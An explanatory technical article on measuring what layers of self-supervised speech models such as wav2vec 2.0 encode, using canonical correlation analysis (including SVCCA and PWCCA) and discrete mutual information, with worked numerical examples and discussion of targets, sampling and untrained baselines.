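# Measuring what a neural representation encodes with canonical correlation and discrete mutual information

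## What is being measured, and the two statistics that measure it

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set by training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The network's designers choose how long each list is, but usually nobody knows what the numbers in it stand for. To find out, researchers compare the lists with properties that people already have names for, such as the speech sound or word at a given moment in a network that processes speech. Most do this by training a small classifier on the lists. Two older statistics, canonical correlation and mutual information, can make the comparison without a classifier.

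### Layers, representations and targets

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that turns speech into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. The model was trained to pick out the true content of a hidden stretch of audio from among wrong candidates, so it needed no transcripts. Its first layers slide small filters along the sound wave and output one vector about every 20 milliseconds, each computed from 25 milliseconds of sound. These vectors then pass through a transformer, a stack of layers in which each moment of the recording can draw on every other moment. The smaller version has 12 transformer layers, and each outputs 768 numbers per time step.

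If "agree" lasts 0.4 seconds, it covers about 20 time steps, so every layer yields about 20 vectors for it. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021), the source of the "agree" example, averages these into one vector per layer. A representation is a vector that a network computes for a piece of input at a given layer. The representation of this "agree" at layer 7 is 768 numbers, and the transformer's twelve layers give twelve representations of the word.

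If the same speaker said "agree" in another sentence, the numbers would be different, because the transformer mixes in information from the surrounding speech. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls such vectors contextualised, and calls a vector localised if it depends only on a short stretch of the input. This mixing affects how to interpret comparisons between layers. As Pasad and colleagues point out, the vector for one word can gain information about that word at a deeper layer, because neighbouring words contribute to it, and it can lose information that has only moved to other positions in the recording.

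A layer encodes a property of a word, in the sense used here, to the extent that the layer's representation of the word and the property depend on each other statistically. Testing this takes many examples, because the 768 numbers that represent a single word such as "agree" at layer 7 aren't labelled with what they mean. A researcher collects several thousand spoken words, records each one's layer 7 representation and the property of interest, called the target, and checks whether the two vary together. The target can be a discrete label, such as the word's identity out of a list of 500, or a vector. Pasad and colleagues use GloVe embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from written text that tend to be similar for words with similar meanings, and another set of embeddings that reflects how words sound.

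That is a modest meaning, and a more careful one than some in the literature. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers speak of the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of information in a representation, often without defining the terms. Statistical dependence has more than one definition, and the two statistics are based on different ones.

### Correlation and mutual information

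Correlation starts from covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be above their averages at the same time:

$$\mathrm{cov}(x,y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})$$

Suppose that one of the 768 coordinates has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 for four spoken words, and that the last two words are "agree". Write the target as 0, 0, 1, 1. The averages are 4 and 0.5, the four products are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the covariance is 1. On its own this figure means little, because multiplying the coordinate by ten would make it 10. Correlation removes the dependence on scale by dividing by the two standard deviations (the typical distances from the average):

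$$\mathrm{corr}(x,y)=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}$$

The standard deviations here are 2.24 and 0.5, so the correlation is 0.89. Correlation always lies between −1 and 1. A correlation of 0 means the two quantities have no linear relationship, but they may still be related in another way. For example, if x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and y is the square of x, their correlation is 0 even though x determines y.

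Mutual information catches that case. It builds on entropy, the uncertainty about which value a quantity will take:

$$H(Y)=-\sum_{y}p(y)\log p(y)$$

If a sample contains only the words "agree" and "degree", in equal numbers, the entropy of the label is 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2). If nine tenths of the sample are "agree", the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because a guess would usually be right. For 500 equally frequent words, the entropy is about 9 bits, or 6.2 with natural logarithms, and 6.2 is the maximum that Pasad and colleagues give for their word scores.

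The mutual information of two quantities is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. For the squared values above, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information equals the entropy of y, 0.92 bits.

In an example closer to speech, the representations of 100 spoken words, 50 "agree" and 50 "degree", fall into two groups. The first group contains 40 "agree" and 10 "degree", and the second contains 10 "agree" and 40 "degree". Knowing the group reduces the uncertainty about the word from 1 bit to 0.72, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Guessing the more common word in each group would give 80% accuracy, which sounds much better than 0.28 out of 1, although both figures describe the same grouping. The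 mutual information would be 1 bit if the groups separated the words perfectly, and 0 if each group contained 25 of each word.

Mutual information can be used with labels that have no numerical order, such as "agree" and "degree". But it requires probabilities, and the simplest way to estimate them is to count how often values occur together. This doesn't work directly on vectors of 768 continuous values, because practically every vector in a sample occurs only once. Each vector would therefore appear to determine its label perfectly, and the estimated mutual information would be at its maximum whatever the network had learned.

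### Trained probes and the two alternatives

A trained probe is a classifier or regressor that a researcher fits by gradient descent, that is by repeated small corrections that reduce its errors, to predict the target from the representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the linear form as

$$\hat{y}=g(Wh+b)$$

where h is the representation, W a table of weights, b a list of offsets, and g a function that turns the resulting scores into a prediction. For 500 words and 768 coordinates, W has 384,000 entries. If the probe then identifies words well in recordings that it was not trained on, the information must have been available in the vectors. Belinkov remarks that training a probe can itself be seen as estimating the mutual information between representation and property, so the probe and the statistics are not after entirely different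 things.

Some researchers nevertheless wanted to do without a trained classifier. Pasad and colleagues give two reasons. Training classifiers for every layer, model and property adds up, and it is unclear how the results depend on the classifier's design. The second concern is greater with a larger probe, which may "learn the task", as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) puts it, so that a high score reflects the probe's own learning as well as the representation. A larger probe also needs more labelled data.

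Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) applies correlation to whole vectors. Looking at one coordinate at a time can miss information that is spread across several. If two coordinates have the values 2, −4, 4, −2 and −4, 2, −2, 4 for four spoken words, of which the last two are again "agree", each coordinate has a correlation of only 0.32 with the label, but their sum, −2, −2, 2, 2, has a correlation of 1. Information is also spread out like this in real networks. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) examined a network trained to classify small photographs, and their results suggest that its most useful directions were each spread over five or more neurons on average.

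A weighted sum of coordinates, like the plain sum in the example, is a linear projection. CCA finds the projection of the representation and the projection of the target that correlate most highly with each other. It then finds further pairs in the same way, requiring each new projection to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones on its side, until there are as many pairs as coordinates in the shorter of the two vectors. The correlations of these pairs are the canonical correlations, each between 0 and 1, and the score is some average of them. An embedding such as GloVe can go into CCA directly. A label must first be converted to a vector, usually a one-hot vector. For a set of 500 words, the vector for "agree" has 500 coordinates, with a 1 in the position for "agree" and 0 everywhere else.

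Discrete mutual information (discrete MI) avoids the counting problem by grouping representations into clusters of nearby vectors. A cluster number then replaces the 768 coordinates of each spoken "agree", and the calculation is the same as for the "agree" and "degree" table, with more rows and columns. Discrete MI suits labels and, unlike CCA, can in principle detect nonlinear relations. Dividing it by the entropy of the labels gives normalised MI, which is 1 when the cluster determines the label.

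Both methods fit parameters to the data. CCA fits the weights of its projections. With 768 coordinates and 500 words, there are 384,000 weights on the representation's side alone, as many as in the linear probe. Discrete MI requires fitting cluster centres, the average points around which the groups form. Pasad and colleagues used 5,000 clusters for words, which comes to 3.84 million fitted values for vectors of 768 numbers, and they fitted them on about 427,000 spoken words. Pasad's doctoral thesis, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), which compares several such tools, lists "None" under learnable parameters for discrete MI, but this is defensible only if clustering counts as data preparation.

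"Without training" here means without a classifier trained by gradient descent, so the researcher does not have to choose a classifier's architecture, a learning rate or when to stop training. CCA has an exact solution that can be computed with standard matrix algebra, and the same data and settings always give the same answer. Clustering results can vary with the starting point, and the researcher has to choose the number of clusters. However, the clustering step does not use the labels, so it cannot fit the groups to the target, whereas CCA chooses its projections to match the target, much as a probe does. The drawback is that discrete MI may miss a property that is present in the vectors but has little effect on which of them lie close together.

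### Where the approach came from

The statistician Harold Hotelling introduced CCA in 1936 to relate two sets of measurements. Psychologists, for example, can use it to see what two personality questionnaires have in common. Raghu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet used it to compare the representations of deep networks, although others had applied it to modelled and measured brain activity and to word embeddings in several languages. Their method, SVCCA, first drops the directions in which the vectors vary little and then runs CCA. They used it to compare networks with each other and with themselves at earlier points in training. An important advantage was that it took little computation, because it didn't require training an auxiliary network for each comparison. They could therefore compare every layer at every stage of training with every layer of the finished network. They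 also correlated layers with the network's own output score for a given class, such as fire engines or a breed of dog. In 2018 Morcos, Raghu and Bengio introduced projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which replaces the plain average of the canonical correlations with a weighted one that favours directions accounting for more of the representation.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) applied both statistics to representations of text in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces, clustered their representations at each layer, and computed the mutual information between cluster and word. Earlier researchers had instead divided each neuron's range of values into bins, which was workable for layers of at most 12 neurons but not for the 512 in these models. Voita et al. were wary of relying on their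 estimates, because mutual information is hard to estimate from finite samples in many dimensions, so they used PWCCA to check and extend their findings. They still used CCA only to compare one set of representations with another.

In 2021, Pasad, Chou and Livescu applied both statistics to speech, using them to compare the representations in wav2vec 2.0 with data from outside the model. They measured discrete MI between the representations and labels for speech sounds and words, and used PWCCA to compare the representations with standard acoustic features and with the two sets of word embeddings. They repeated each measurement at every layer to get a curve for each property, called a layer profile. In the 2025 thesis, Pasad extended the analysis to fifteen speech models and, for speech sounds and words, relied mainly on PWCCA with one-hot vectors, so that one statistic could cover both labels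 and embeddings.

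## Preparing the data: units, targets and samples

CCA and discrete MI both take a list of pairs, each containing a representation and its target. To build the list, a researcher must choose a stretch of speech to represent, a property to compare it with, and a set of examples. Pasad and colleagues made most of these choices for speech in 2021, and others have followed them. For example, Clark, Cevoli and colleagues averaged vectors in the same way and used the same numbers of clusters in *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions* (2024).

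### Frames, phones, words and sentences

The smallest unit is the frame, a single time step of the network. If the target also has one vector per time step, the two series must line up in time. Standard acoustic features cover 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds, whereas wav2vec 2.0 outputs a vector every 20 milliseconds, so the researcher downsamples the features. The network's earliest filter layers output vectors more often than every 10 milliseconds, so for those layers the researcher averages neighbouring network vectors instead.

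For longer units, the researcher needs to know where each one starts and ends. Pasad and colleagues got these times from the Montreal Forced Aligner, a program that uses a transcript to locate every word and phone (a single speech sound) in a recording. A forced aligner looks up how each word is pronounced, strings the phones together, and searches for the timing that best fits the audio. The alignment is "forced" because the program can change only the timing of the sequence. If it places "agree" between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds, the word gets time steps 60 to 79. These alignments are a program's estimates, although Pasad's 2025 thesis describes them as ground truth. An error of one time step is 5% of a 0.4-second word and 20% of a 0.1-second phone.

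To represent a word, the researcher runs the whole recording through the network and then selects the word's vectors. Cutting the word out of the audio first would remove the surrounding speech that the transformer uses as context. Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2024) kept this context in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* because people normally use these models on continuous speech.

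For phones, Pasad and colleagues average only the vectors from the central third of the segment. Speakers start moving their lips and tongue towards the next sound before the current one has ended, so the edges of a phone carry traces of its neighbours, an effect called coarticulation. A 0.12-second phone covers six time steps, so they average the middle two. Dropping the edges should also make small alignment errors less harmful.

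Averaging the vectors over a whole word, as with "agree" earlier, is called mean pooling. CCA needs vectors of equal length, and words vary in duration, so some step like this is necessary. Mean pooling also makes layers comparable when they produce vectors at different rates. For example, some versions of the model that Clark and colleagues examined have layers with one vector every 20, 40 or 80 milliseconds. But an average ignores order. If each vector reflected only the sound at its own moment, "tap" and "pat" would have nearly the same average. This is less of a problem with contextualised vectors.

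Averaging all of a word's vectors does little harm to the CCA score, even though the edges of the segment carry less information about word identity than the middle. Pasad tested this by averaging each quarter of a word separately. If "agree" spans 20 time steps, for example, the average of each quarter's five vectors is compared with the average of all 20. The second and third quarters correlated with word identity as highly as the whole word did in every model Pasad examined. Pasad, Chien and colleagues had also tried single frames from five evenly spaced positions, and the centre frame did as well as the full average.

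The result is less clear without a fitted projection. In acoustic word discrimination, the task is to decide whether two recordings contain the same word, here using the cosine similarity of their vectors. The second quarter alone beat the full average for the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0, but the full average beat every quarter for WavLM, which was trained on speech with added noise and overlapping voices. Pasad's explanation is that CCA can find a projection that recovers the word even when the raw similarity between vectors does not reveal it. Clustering also uses raw distances between vectors, so the pooling method may matter more for discrete MI than for CCA.

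Neither statistic works well for whole sentences, because hardly any sentence occurs often enough to serve as a class. Pasad instead averaged the vectors in each sentence and compared the cosine similarity of each pair of sentences with people's 0-to-5 ratings of how close their meanings were. The test had 638 sentence pairs, each read by four speakers.

### What each target measures

The table lists the six targets in Pasad's thesis. Each tests for a particular property, but a representation can correlate with the target for other reasons. The last column gives the most obvious of these.

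| Target | Unit | Dimensions | Example | Intended property | What else can raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel filter banks | frame | 80 | energy in 80 frequency bands | the spectrum of the sound | the speaker's voice, background noise |
| One-hot phones | phone | 39 | one 1 and 38 zeros | which speech sound it is | any acoustic difference between phones |
| One-hot words | word | 500 | "agree": one 1 and 499 zeros | which word it is | sound, grammar and meaning |
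| Acoustically grounded word embeddings | word | 128 | similar vectors for words that sound alike | pronunciation | anything else that helps to tell recorded words apart |
| Part-of-speech vectors | word | 45 | "light": 0.52 noun, 0.41 adjective, 0.05 proper noun, 0.02 verb | usual grammatical role | the sound of short, common words |
| Sense vectors | word | 41 | "family": 0.96 group, 0.04 act | broad category of meaning | whether the word is a noun or a verb |

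Mel filter banks, the standard acoustic features mentioned above, measure how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands, which are narrower at low pitches, roughly as in human hearing. A high correlation means that the network has learned something close to these hand-designed features, but it doesn't show that the network has separated speech from other sounds.

One-hot vectors treat all classes as equally different. The vector for "p" is as far from "b" as it is from "s", although "p" and "b" sound much more alike. This is convenient for testing whether the network distinguishes the classes, but a high score for one-hot words does not show how it does so. The network might have learned how the words sound, what they mean, or both. Pasad used the three other word targets to separate these possibilities.

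Acoustically grounded word embeddings are the sound-based embeddings from the 2021 study. Training produces one set of vectors for written words and another for recordings, moving vectors of the same word closer together and those of different words further apart. Words that sound alike end up close together even if their spelling differs, so "new" and "knew" should have similar vectors, although their one-hot vectors are orthogonal. Pasad used embeddings trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings that was also the source of the speech for the CCA experiments.

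Tsvetkov and colleagues built the part-of-speech vectors from the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text in which every word has a grammatical tag. Each word's vector has 45 numbers, one for each tag, giving the share of the word's occurrences that have that tag. For example, "light" is a noun in 52% of cases and an adjective in 41%. The vector is the same for every recording of the word, whether the speaker says "a light box" or "turn on the light". A high score therefore shows only that the network's representations reflect the roles words usually have, not that they encode the role of "light" in a particular sentence. Because news text differs from audiobooks, Pasad repeated the analysis with vectors from a corpus that contains literature and found similar layer profiles.

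The sense vectors come from SemCor, a body of text in which each word is labelled with its meaning. They give the share of a word's uses that fall in each of 26 noun categories and 15 verb categories. In these vectors, the words closest to "family" are "government", "leaders", "elite" and "platoon", which all refer to groups. In GloVe, the text-based embeddings that Pasad and colleagues used in 2021, its neighbours include "husband", "father" and "mother".

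Pasad, Chien and colleagues stopped using GloVe because such embeddings mix grammar with meaning, although they may well contain richer information about words. The sense vectors separate the two better, but not entirely. The vector for "hamper", for example, has 0.33 for artifacts, a noun category, and 0.67 for change, a verb category. Adding up the noun categories gives the share of uses in which a word is a noun, and CCA can find this sum because it is a projection of the vector. A network that encoded only the difference between nouns and verbs would therefore still get some credit for encoding meaning. Clark and colleagues kept GloVe as their measure of meaning, so their scores for meaning and Pasad's do not measure quite the same thing.

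### How many examples, and of what

Pasad used the following samples for CCA, all from LibriSpeech. The last column is the number of examples divided by the number of classes or words.

| Target | Examples | Different classes or words | Examples of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mel filter banks | about 180,000 frames | none | none |
| One-hot phones | about 7,000 phones | 39 | about 180 |
| One-hot words | about 7,000 words | 500 | about 14 |
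| Part-of-speech vectors | 314,000 words | 8,500 | about 37 |
| Sense vectors | 167,000 words | 4,000 | about 42 |

The 180,000 frames come from only 500 utterances, or about an hour of speech. Neighbouring frames are also far from independent, since their windows overlap and the transformer mixes information between them. The samples for part-of-speech and sense vectors are larger because these targets cover thousands of words. Many of these words are too rare to appear in the small development portion of LibriSpeech, so Pasad drew the samples from the training portion, where each word also occurs in more voices and contexts.

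Choosing different examples made no significant difference to the results, so Pasad fixed the counts. This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on which 7,000 words are sampled, but they can still change with the number of examples.

For phones and words, Pasad aimed at roughly equal numbers of examples per class. In ordinary English about one word in twenty is "the", so a natural sample of 7,000 words would contain it some 350 times and many other words once or never. A score from such a sample would mostly reflect how the network represents a few very common words. For discrete MI, unequal classes also lower the entropy of the labels, as in the sample that was nine tenths "agree", and therefore the highest possible score. In addition, the clustering step places centres so that every vector is close to one, so it would tend to place many centres among the examples of "the" and leave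 rare words to share.

Balancing may matter less than these reasons suggest. Pasad and colleagues also fitted the clusters on examples drawn evenly from the data, without balancing the classes, and found similar layer profiles. Balancing also excludes words with too few recordings and gives the remaining words a weight that they don't have in speech. A researcher studying how well a network represents speech as people produce it might reasonably prefer the natural sample.

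### The untrained network as a baseline

A layer may score well on phones because the network has learned to distinguish them, or just because it passes on phone information already in the audio. A network with random weights still turns different sounds into different vectors, so some of this information gets through without any training. A useful control is therefore to run the same recordings through an untrained copy of the network and compute the same scores.

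Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-supervised Speech Models*, used randomly initialised networks to test whether the shape of a layer profile could come from the architecture itself. The networks had 7 filter layers and 12 or 24 transformer layers, the same structure as most of the models they studied. They compared each transformer layer with the input to the first one. The similarity changed little from layer to layer in the untrained networks, but changed markedly with depth in the trained models. In some trained models, such as wav2vec 2.0, it fell and then rose again, so that pattern must come from training.

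In the filter layers, correlation with mel filter banks varied from layer to layer even in the untrained network, presumably because sliding filters along a sound wave resembles the way engineers compute those features. But the untrained network's correlations were no higher than the lowest ones in the trained models, so the architecture accounts for only a small part of the trained models' high scores.

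Pasad concluded from the results for frames, phones and words that architecture did not explain the profiles, and left the untrained network out of the later comparisons with pronunciation, grammar and meaning. It would have been better to keep it. An untrained network has learned no grammar, but its outputs still carry information about sound, and many English function words, such as "the" and "of", are short and sound unlike most nouns. The untrained network could therefore score above zero on the part-of-speech vectors, and without that baseline we can't tell how much of the trained network's score comes from these differences in sound.

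The difference between trained and untrained networks is sometimes small. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) compared three speech models with untrained versions of them. For one model, a classifier that identified phonemes (the speech sounds that distinguish words) from short stretches of speech did only slightly better on the trained network. A researcher who tested only the trained network could easily have attributed the classifier's performance to training. The difference was robust in all three models when the representations covered whole utterances, and the paper recommends always reporting results for untrained networks.

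Random weights show what the architecture contributes, but not whether the network had to be trained on speech. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (2023) tests this by comparing three versions of HuBERT, a model that learns by predicting which cluster a hidden stretch of audio belongs to. One version was trained on speech, another was trained on other sounds, and the third has random weights. If the version trained on other sounds does as well as the one trained on speech, the property comes from learning about sound in general. The study used a classifier, but the same control would work with CCA or discrete MI.

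An untrained network can score well above chance, the level that shuffled labels would produce, because its vectors still depend on the recording. A trained layer can therefore score far above chance and still encode no more about a property than a layer with random weights does.

### Which statistic for which target

CCA is the measure to use when the target is a vector, such as a mel filter bank or a word embedding. For labels, discrete MI is the better choice if there are enough recordings to fit the clusters on a separate sample. Pasad used 187,000 examples for this, even with only 39 phones. If there are too few recordings, or if one statistic should cover both labels and vectors, as in Pasad's thesis, the labels can be encoded as one-hot vectors and measured with CCA instead.

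## Computing canonical correlations with embeddings and with labels

Canonical correlations are computed the same way for an embedding and for a one-hot vector. A researcher centres the coordinates, whitens both sides, and takes the singular values of the covariance between the whitened sides. To draw a layer profile, the researcher must then reduce these correlations to one number per layer, and the common ways of doing so can give very different results.

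### From covariances to canonical correlations

Let x be the representation, with $d_x$ coordinates, and y the target, with $d_y$ coordinates. Centring means subtracting each coordinate's average over all examples. After that, CCA needs only three tables of covariances. $C_{xx}$ holds the covariance of every pair of coordinates in the representation, $C_{yy}$ does the same for the target, and $C_{xy}$ holds the covariance of each coordinate of the representation with each coordinate of the target. If a and b are the weights of two projections, their correlation is

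$$\mathrm{corr}(a^\top x,\,b^\top y)=\frac{a^\top C_{xy}\,b}{\sqrt{a^\top C_{xx}\,a}\,\sqrt{b^\top C_{yy}\,b}}$$

CCA finds the a and b that maximize this fraction. This is hard to do directly because changing a changes both the numerator and the denominator. Whitening solves this by switching to coordinates that are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. In these coordinates, every projection with a weight vector of length 1 has the same variance, so the denominator is fixed and only the numerator has to be maximized.

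In the earlier example of four spoken words, the last two are "agree", and the coordinates are 2, −4, 4, −2 and −4, 2, −2, 4. Each coordinate has a variance of 10, and their covariance is −8. Their sum (−2, −2, 2, 2) and difference (6, −6, 6, −6) are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 6. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives the whitened coordinates −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1, −1, 1, −1. The first has a correlation of 1 with the label, and the second 0. The sum was hard to see in the original coordinates because the difference varied more, and whitening puts both on the same scale.

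In symbols, whitening replaces a with $u=C_{xx}^{1/2}a$ and b with $v=C_{yy}^{1/2}b$. The correlation becomes

$$\frac{u^\top M\,v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},\qquad M=C_{xx}^{-1/2}\,C_{xy}\,C_{yy}^{-1/2}$$

M contains the correlations between the whitened coordinates of the two sides. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard routine in matrix software, splits M into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation:

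$$M=U\Lambda V^\top$$

The stretch factors on the diagonal of Λ, called singular values, are the canonical correlations $\rho_1\ge\rho_2\ge\dots$. The fraction reaches its maximum, $\rho_1$, when u and v are the first columns of U and V. The second columns give the best pair at right angles to the first, and so on. CCA requires the first and second projections to be uncorrelated, which holds exactly when $u_1$ and $u_2$ are at right angles, because the covariance of the two projections is $a_1^\top C_{xx}a_2=u_1^\top u_2$. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) derive CCA this way in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*.

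Pasad gives an equivalent eigenvalue problem, which follows from multiplying M by its transpose:

$$C_{xx}^{-1}C_{xy}\,C_{yy}^{-1}C_{yx}\,a=\rho^2 a,\qquad b=\frac{1}{\rho}\,C_{yy}^{-1}C_{yx}\,a$$

This version can be interpreted as two linear regressions. The first predicts a projection of the representation from the target, and the second predicts the first regression's output from the representation. The result is usually a different projection, but a canonical projection keeps the same weights, multiplied by ρ². If the canonical correlation is 0.9, for example, the weights are multiplied by 0.81.

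Canonical correlations can also be computed without inverting any covariance matrix. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, stack the examples as rows of two centred tables and compute an orthonormal basis for the columns of each, which is a set of uncorrelated columns of length 1 whose linear combinations include all the original columns. If $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are these bases, the canonical correlations are the singular values of $Q_Y^\top Q_X$. They therefore depend only on which columns can be formed as linear combinations of the original coordinates, so multiplying a coordinate by ten, or replacing two coordinates with their sum and difference, leaves them unchanged. Morcos and colleagues consider this invariance an advantage, since the next layer usually applies a linear map anyway, whereas Kornblith and colleagues argue that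 it discards meaningful information.

### Near-zero variances and the constants on the diagonal

Whitening divides each direction by its standard deviation, so when that standard deviation is close to zero, any noise or rounding error in the direction is amplified to the same scale as the other directions. Kornblith and colleagues note that CCA is sensitive to small disturbances when a matrix is badly conditioned, meaning its largest and smallest variances differ enormously.

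With labels, the problem is certain to arise. The coordinates of a one-hot vector always add up to 1, so their sum has a variance of exactly zero and $C_{yy}$ has no inverse. The same is true of Pasad's part-of-speech and sense vectors, because their entries are shares of a whole. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every variance on the diagonal:

$$C_{xx}+\epsilon_x I,\qquad C_{yy}+\epsilon_y I$$

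Statisticians have known this technique since the 1970s as canonical ridge analysis. It shrinks a direction's correlations more the lower its variance. For a direction with variance λ that is uncorrelated with the others, whitening now divides by $\sqrt{\lambda+\epsilon}$ instead of $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which multiplies the direction's correlations by $\sqrt{\lambda/(\lambda+\epsilon)}$. If ε is 0.00001, a direction with a variance of 1 loses practically none of its correlation, one with a variance of ε keeps 71%, and one with a hundredth of that variance keeps 10%.

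Pasad tried three random values between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰ for the constants and kept those that worked best on a held-out tenth of the data. When a combination still made the software fail, Pasad drew another. The choice of constants had little effect on the shape of the layer profiles, but it could change the height of the scores.

The regularisation constants are in the units of the data, so the score depends slightly on scale, which matters when comparing layers. If one layer's vectors are ten times as long as another's, their variances are a hundred times as large, and the same constant affects them much less. A simple precaution is to multiply all of a layer's coordinates by one common factor before running CCA, so that their average variance is 1.

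### Reducing the correlations to one number

CCA produces 128 correlations for each layer when the representation has 768 coordinates and the pronunciation embedding has 128. A small example shows that a layer's score depends heavily on how these correlations are summarised.

Suppose that a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1. The target also has two uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1. The first coordinate of the target has a correlation of 0.2 with the first coordinate of the representation, and the second has a correlation of 0.9 with the second. All other correlations between the two sides are zero. Whitening only requires dividing the first coordinate of the representation by 10, and M is then

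$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The canonical correlations are therefore 0.9 and 0.2. The usual summaries of these two numbers are as follows.

| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Top correlation | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.55 |
| Mean of the squares | 0.425 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 0.20 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the summed singular values | 0.55 |
| PWCCA, weights from the representation | 0.26 |
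| PWCCA, weights from the target | 0.55 |
| Average of the two PWCCA scores | 0.41 |

**The mean.** The plain mean treats every pair of projections as equally important:

$$\bar\rho=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\rho_i,\qquad d=\min(d_x,d_y)$$

One direction of the representation varies a hundred times as much as the other, but that doesn't matter here. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, gives the mean of the canonical correlations and the mean of their squares as the standard summaries. If the target has no more dimensions than the representation, the mean of the squares is the share of variance that linear regression on the representation would explain, averaged over the whitened coordinates of the target. In the example, regression explains 4% of one coordinate and 81% of the other, for an average of 42.5%. The top correlation reflects only the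 best pair of projections.

**SVCCA.** Before running CCA, SVCCA applies a singular value decomposition to each side separately and keeps just enough of the highest-variance directions to reach a threshold, usually 99% of the variance. In the example, the first coordinate of the representation accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%, so SVCCA drops the second, and with it the correlation of 0.9. The target keeps both coordinates, but the representation has only one left, so the only canonical correlation is 0.20.

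This score is sensitive to small changes in variance. If the first coordinate had a variance of 98 instead of 100, its share would be 98.99%, SVCCA would keep both coordinates, and the score would rise from 0.20 to 0.55. The score also depends on how the threshold is defined. Raghu and colleagues describe it in their main text as a share of the variance, but the formula in their appendix sums the singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. By that formula the first coordinate accounts for only 10/11, or 91%, so SVCCA keeps both. Pasad's formula uses variances. Two researchers could therefore apply SVCCA with a threshold of 0.99 to the same data and report different scores, 0.20 and 0.55.

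Raghu and colleagues introduced the threshold because they considered many low-variance directions to be mostly noise. In one of their image networks, 25 directions were enough for nearly the same accuracy as all 512 in a layer. They found these 25 by comparing the layer with the same layer in a second network trained from a different random start, so the experiment is good evidence that a few directions matter but weaker evidence that these are always the ones with high variance. A direction that accounts for 1% of the variance can still carry the property of interest, as in the example. Whether SVCCA should ignore such a direction depends on whether the researcher wants to know what is prominent in the representation or what is available in it.

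The threshold can have odd effects on labels. If 500 words are equally frequent, their one-hot vectors have 499 directions with exactly the same variance. Keeping 99% of the variance means keeping 495 of these directions, and the choice of which four to drop is arbitrary. In a real sample the counts differ slightly, so SVCCA would drop directions that mainly involve the rarest words.

**PWCCA.** Instead of dropping directions, PWCCA gives them different weights. Let $x_j$ be the list of values that coordinate j takes over all the examples, and $h_i$ the list of values of the i-th canonical projection, scaled to length 1. The weight depends on the inner products of $h_i$ with all the coordinates, that is, on the sums of their products over the examples:

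$$\tilde\alpha_i=\sum_{j}\left|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\right|,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\tilde\alpha_i}{\sum_k\tilde\alpha_k},\qquad \mathrm{PWCCA}=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\alpha_i\,\rho_i$$

A projection gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the original coordinates. In the example, each canonical projection matches one coordinate, so the weights are proportional to the standard deviations, 10 and 1. The score is (10 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9)/11, or 0.26. This score is close to SVCCA's 0.20, but it changes only slightly when the variances change slightly.

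Before computing the weights, Morcos and colleagues make the lists $h_i$ exactly orthogonal, because numerical errors can leave them slightly correlated. This step matters more when constants are added to the diagonals, because the projections are then uncorrelated only with respect to the altered covariance matrix.

Morcos and colleagues developed PWCCA after following layers through training. They compared each layer at various times with its final state and found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable, while the 100 that had settled least kept drifting. They took the drifting directions to be noise that a mean should not count fully. They also tested the measures on artificial data, where two networks shared some dimensions and the rest were unrelated noise. As the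 proportion of noise dimensions grew, the plain mean of the correlations dropped sharply, PWCCA changed little, and SVCCA was in between.

This reasoning does not fully carry over to labels and embeddings. When a researcher compares two networks, a pair of projections with a low correlation may be noise on both sides. But if one side is a set of phone labels, a low correlation means that the representation does not linearly distinguish some of the phones. That is part of what the researcher wants to measure, so there is no obvious reason to give the low correlation less weight.

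### Which side supplies the weights

We can also compute the weights from the target by replacing $x_j$ and $h_i$ with their counterparts on that side. In the example, both coordinates of the target have a variance of 1, so the weights are equal and PWCCA gives 0.55, the same as the mean. Both scores are valid, but 0.26 describes how well the target matches the bulk of the representation, while 0.55 describes how well the representation matches the bulk of the target. Averaging them gives a score that doesn't depend on the order of the two sides, here 0.41.

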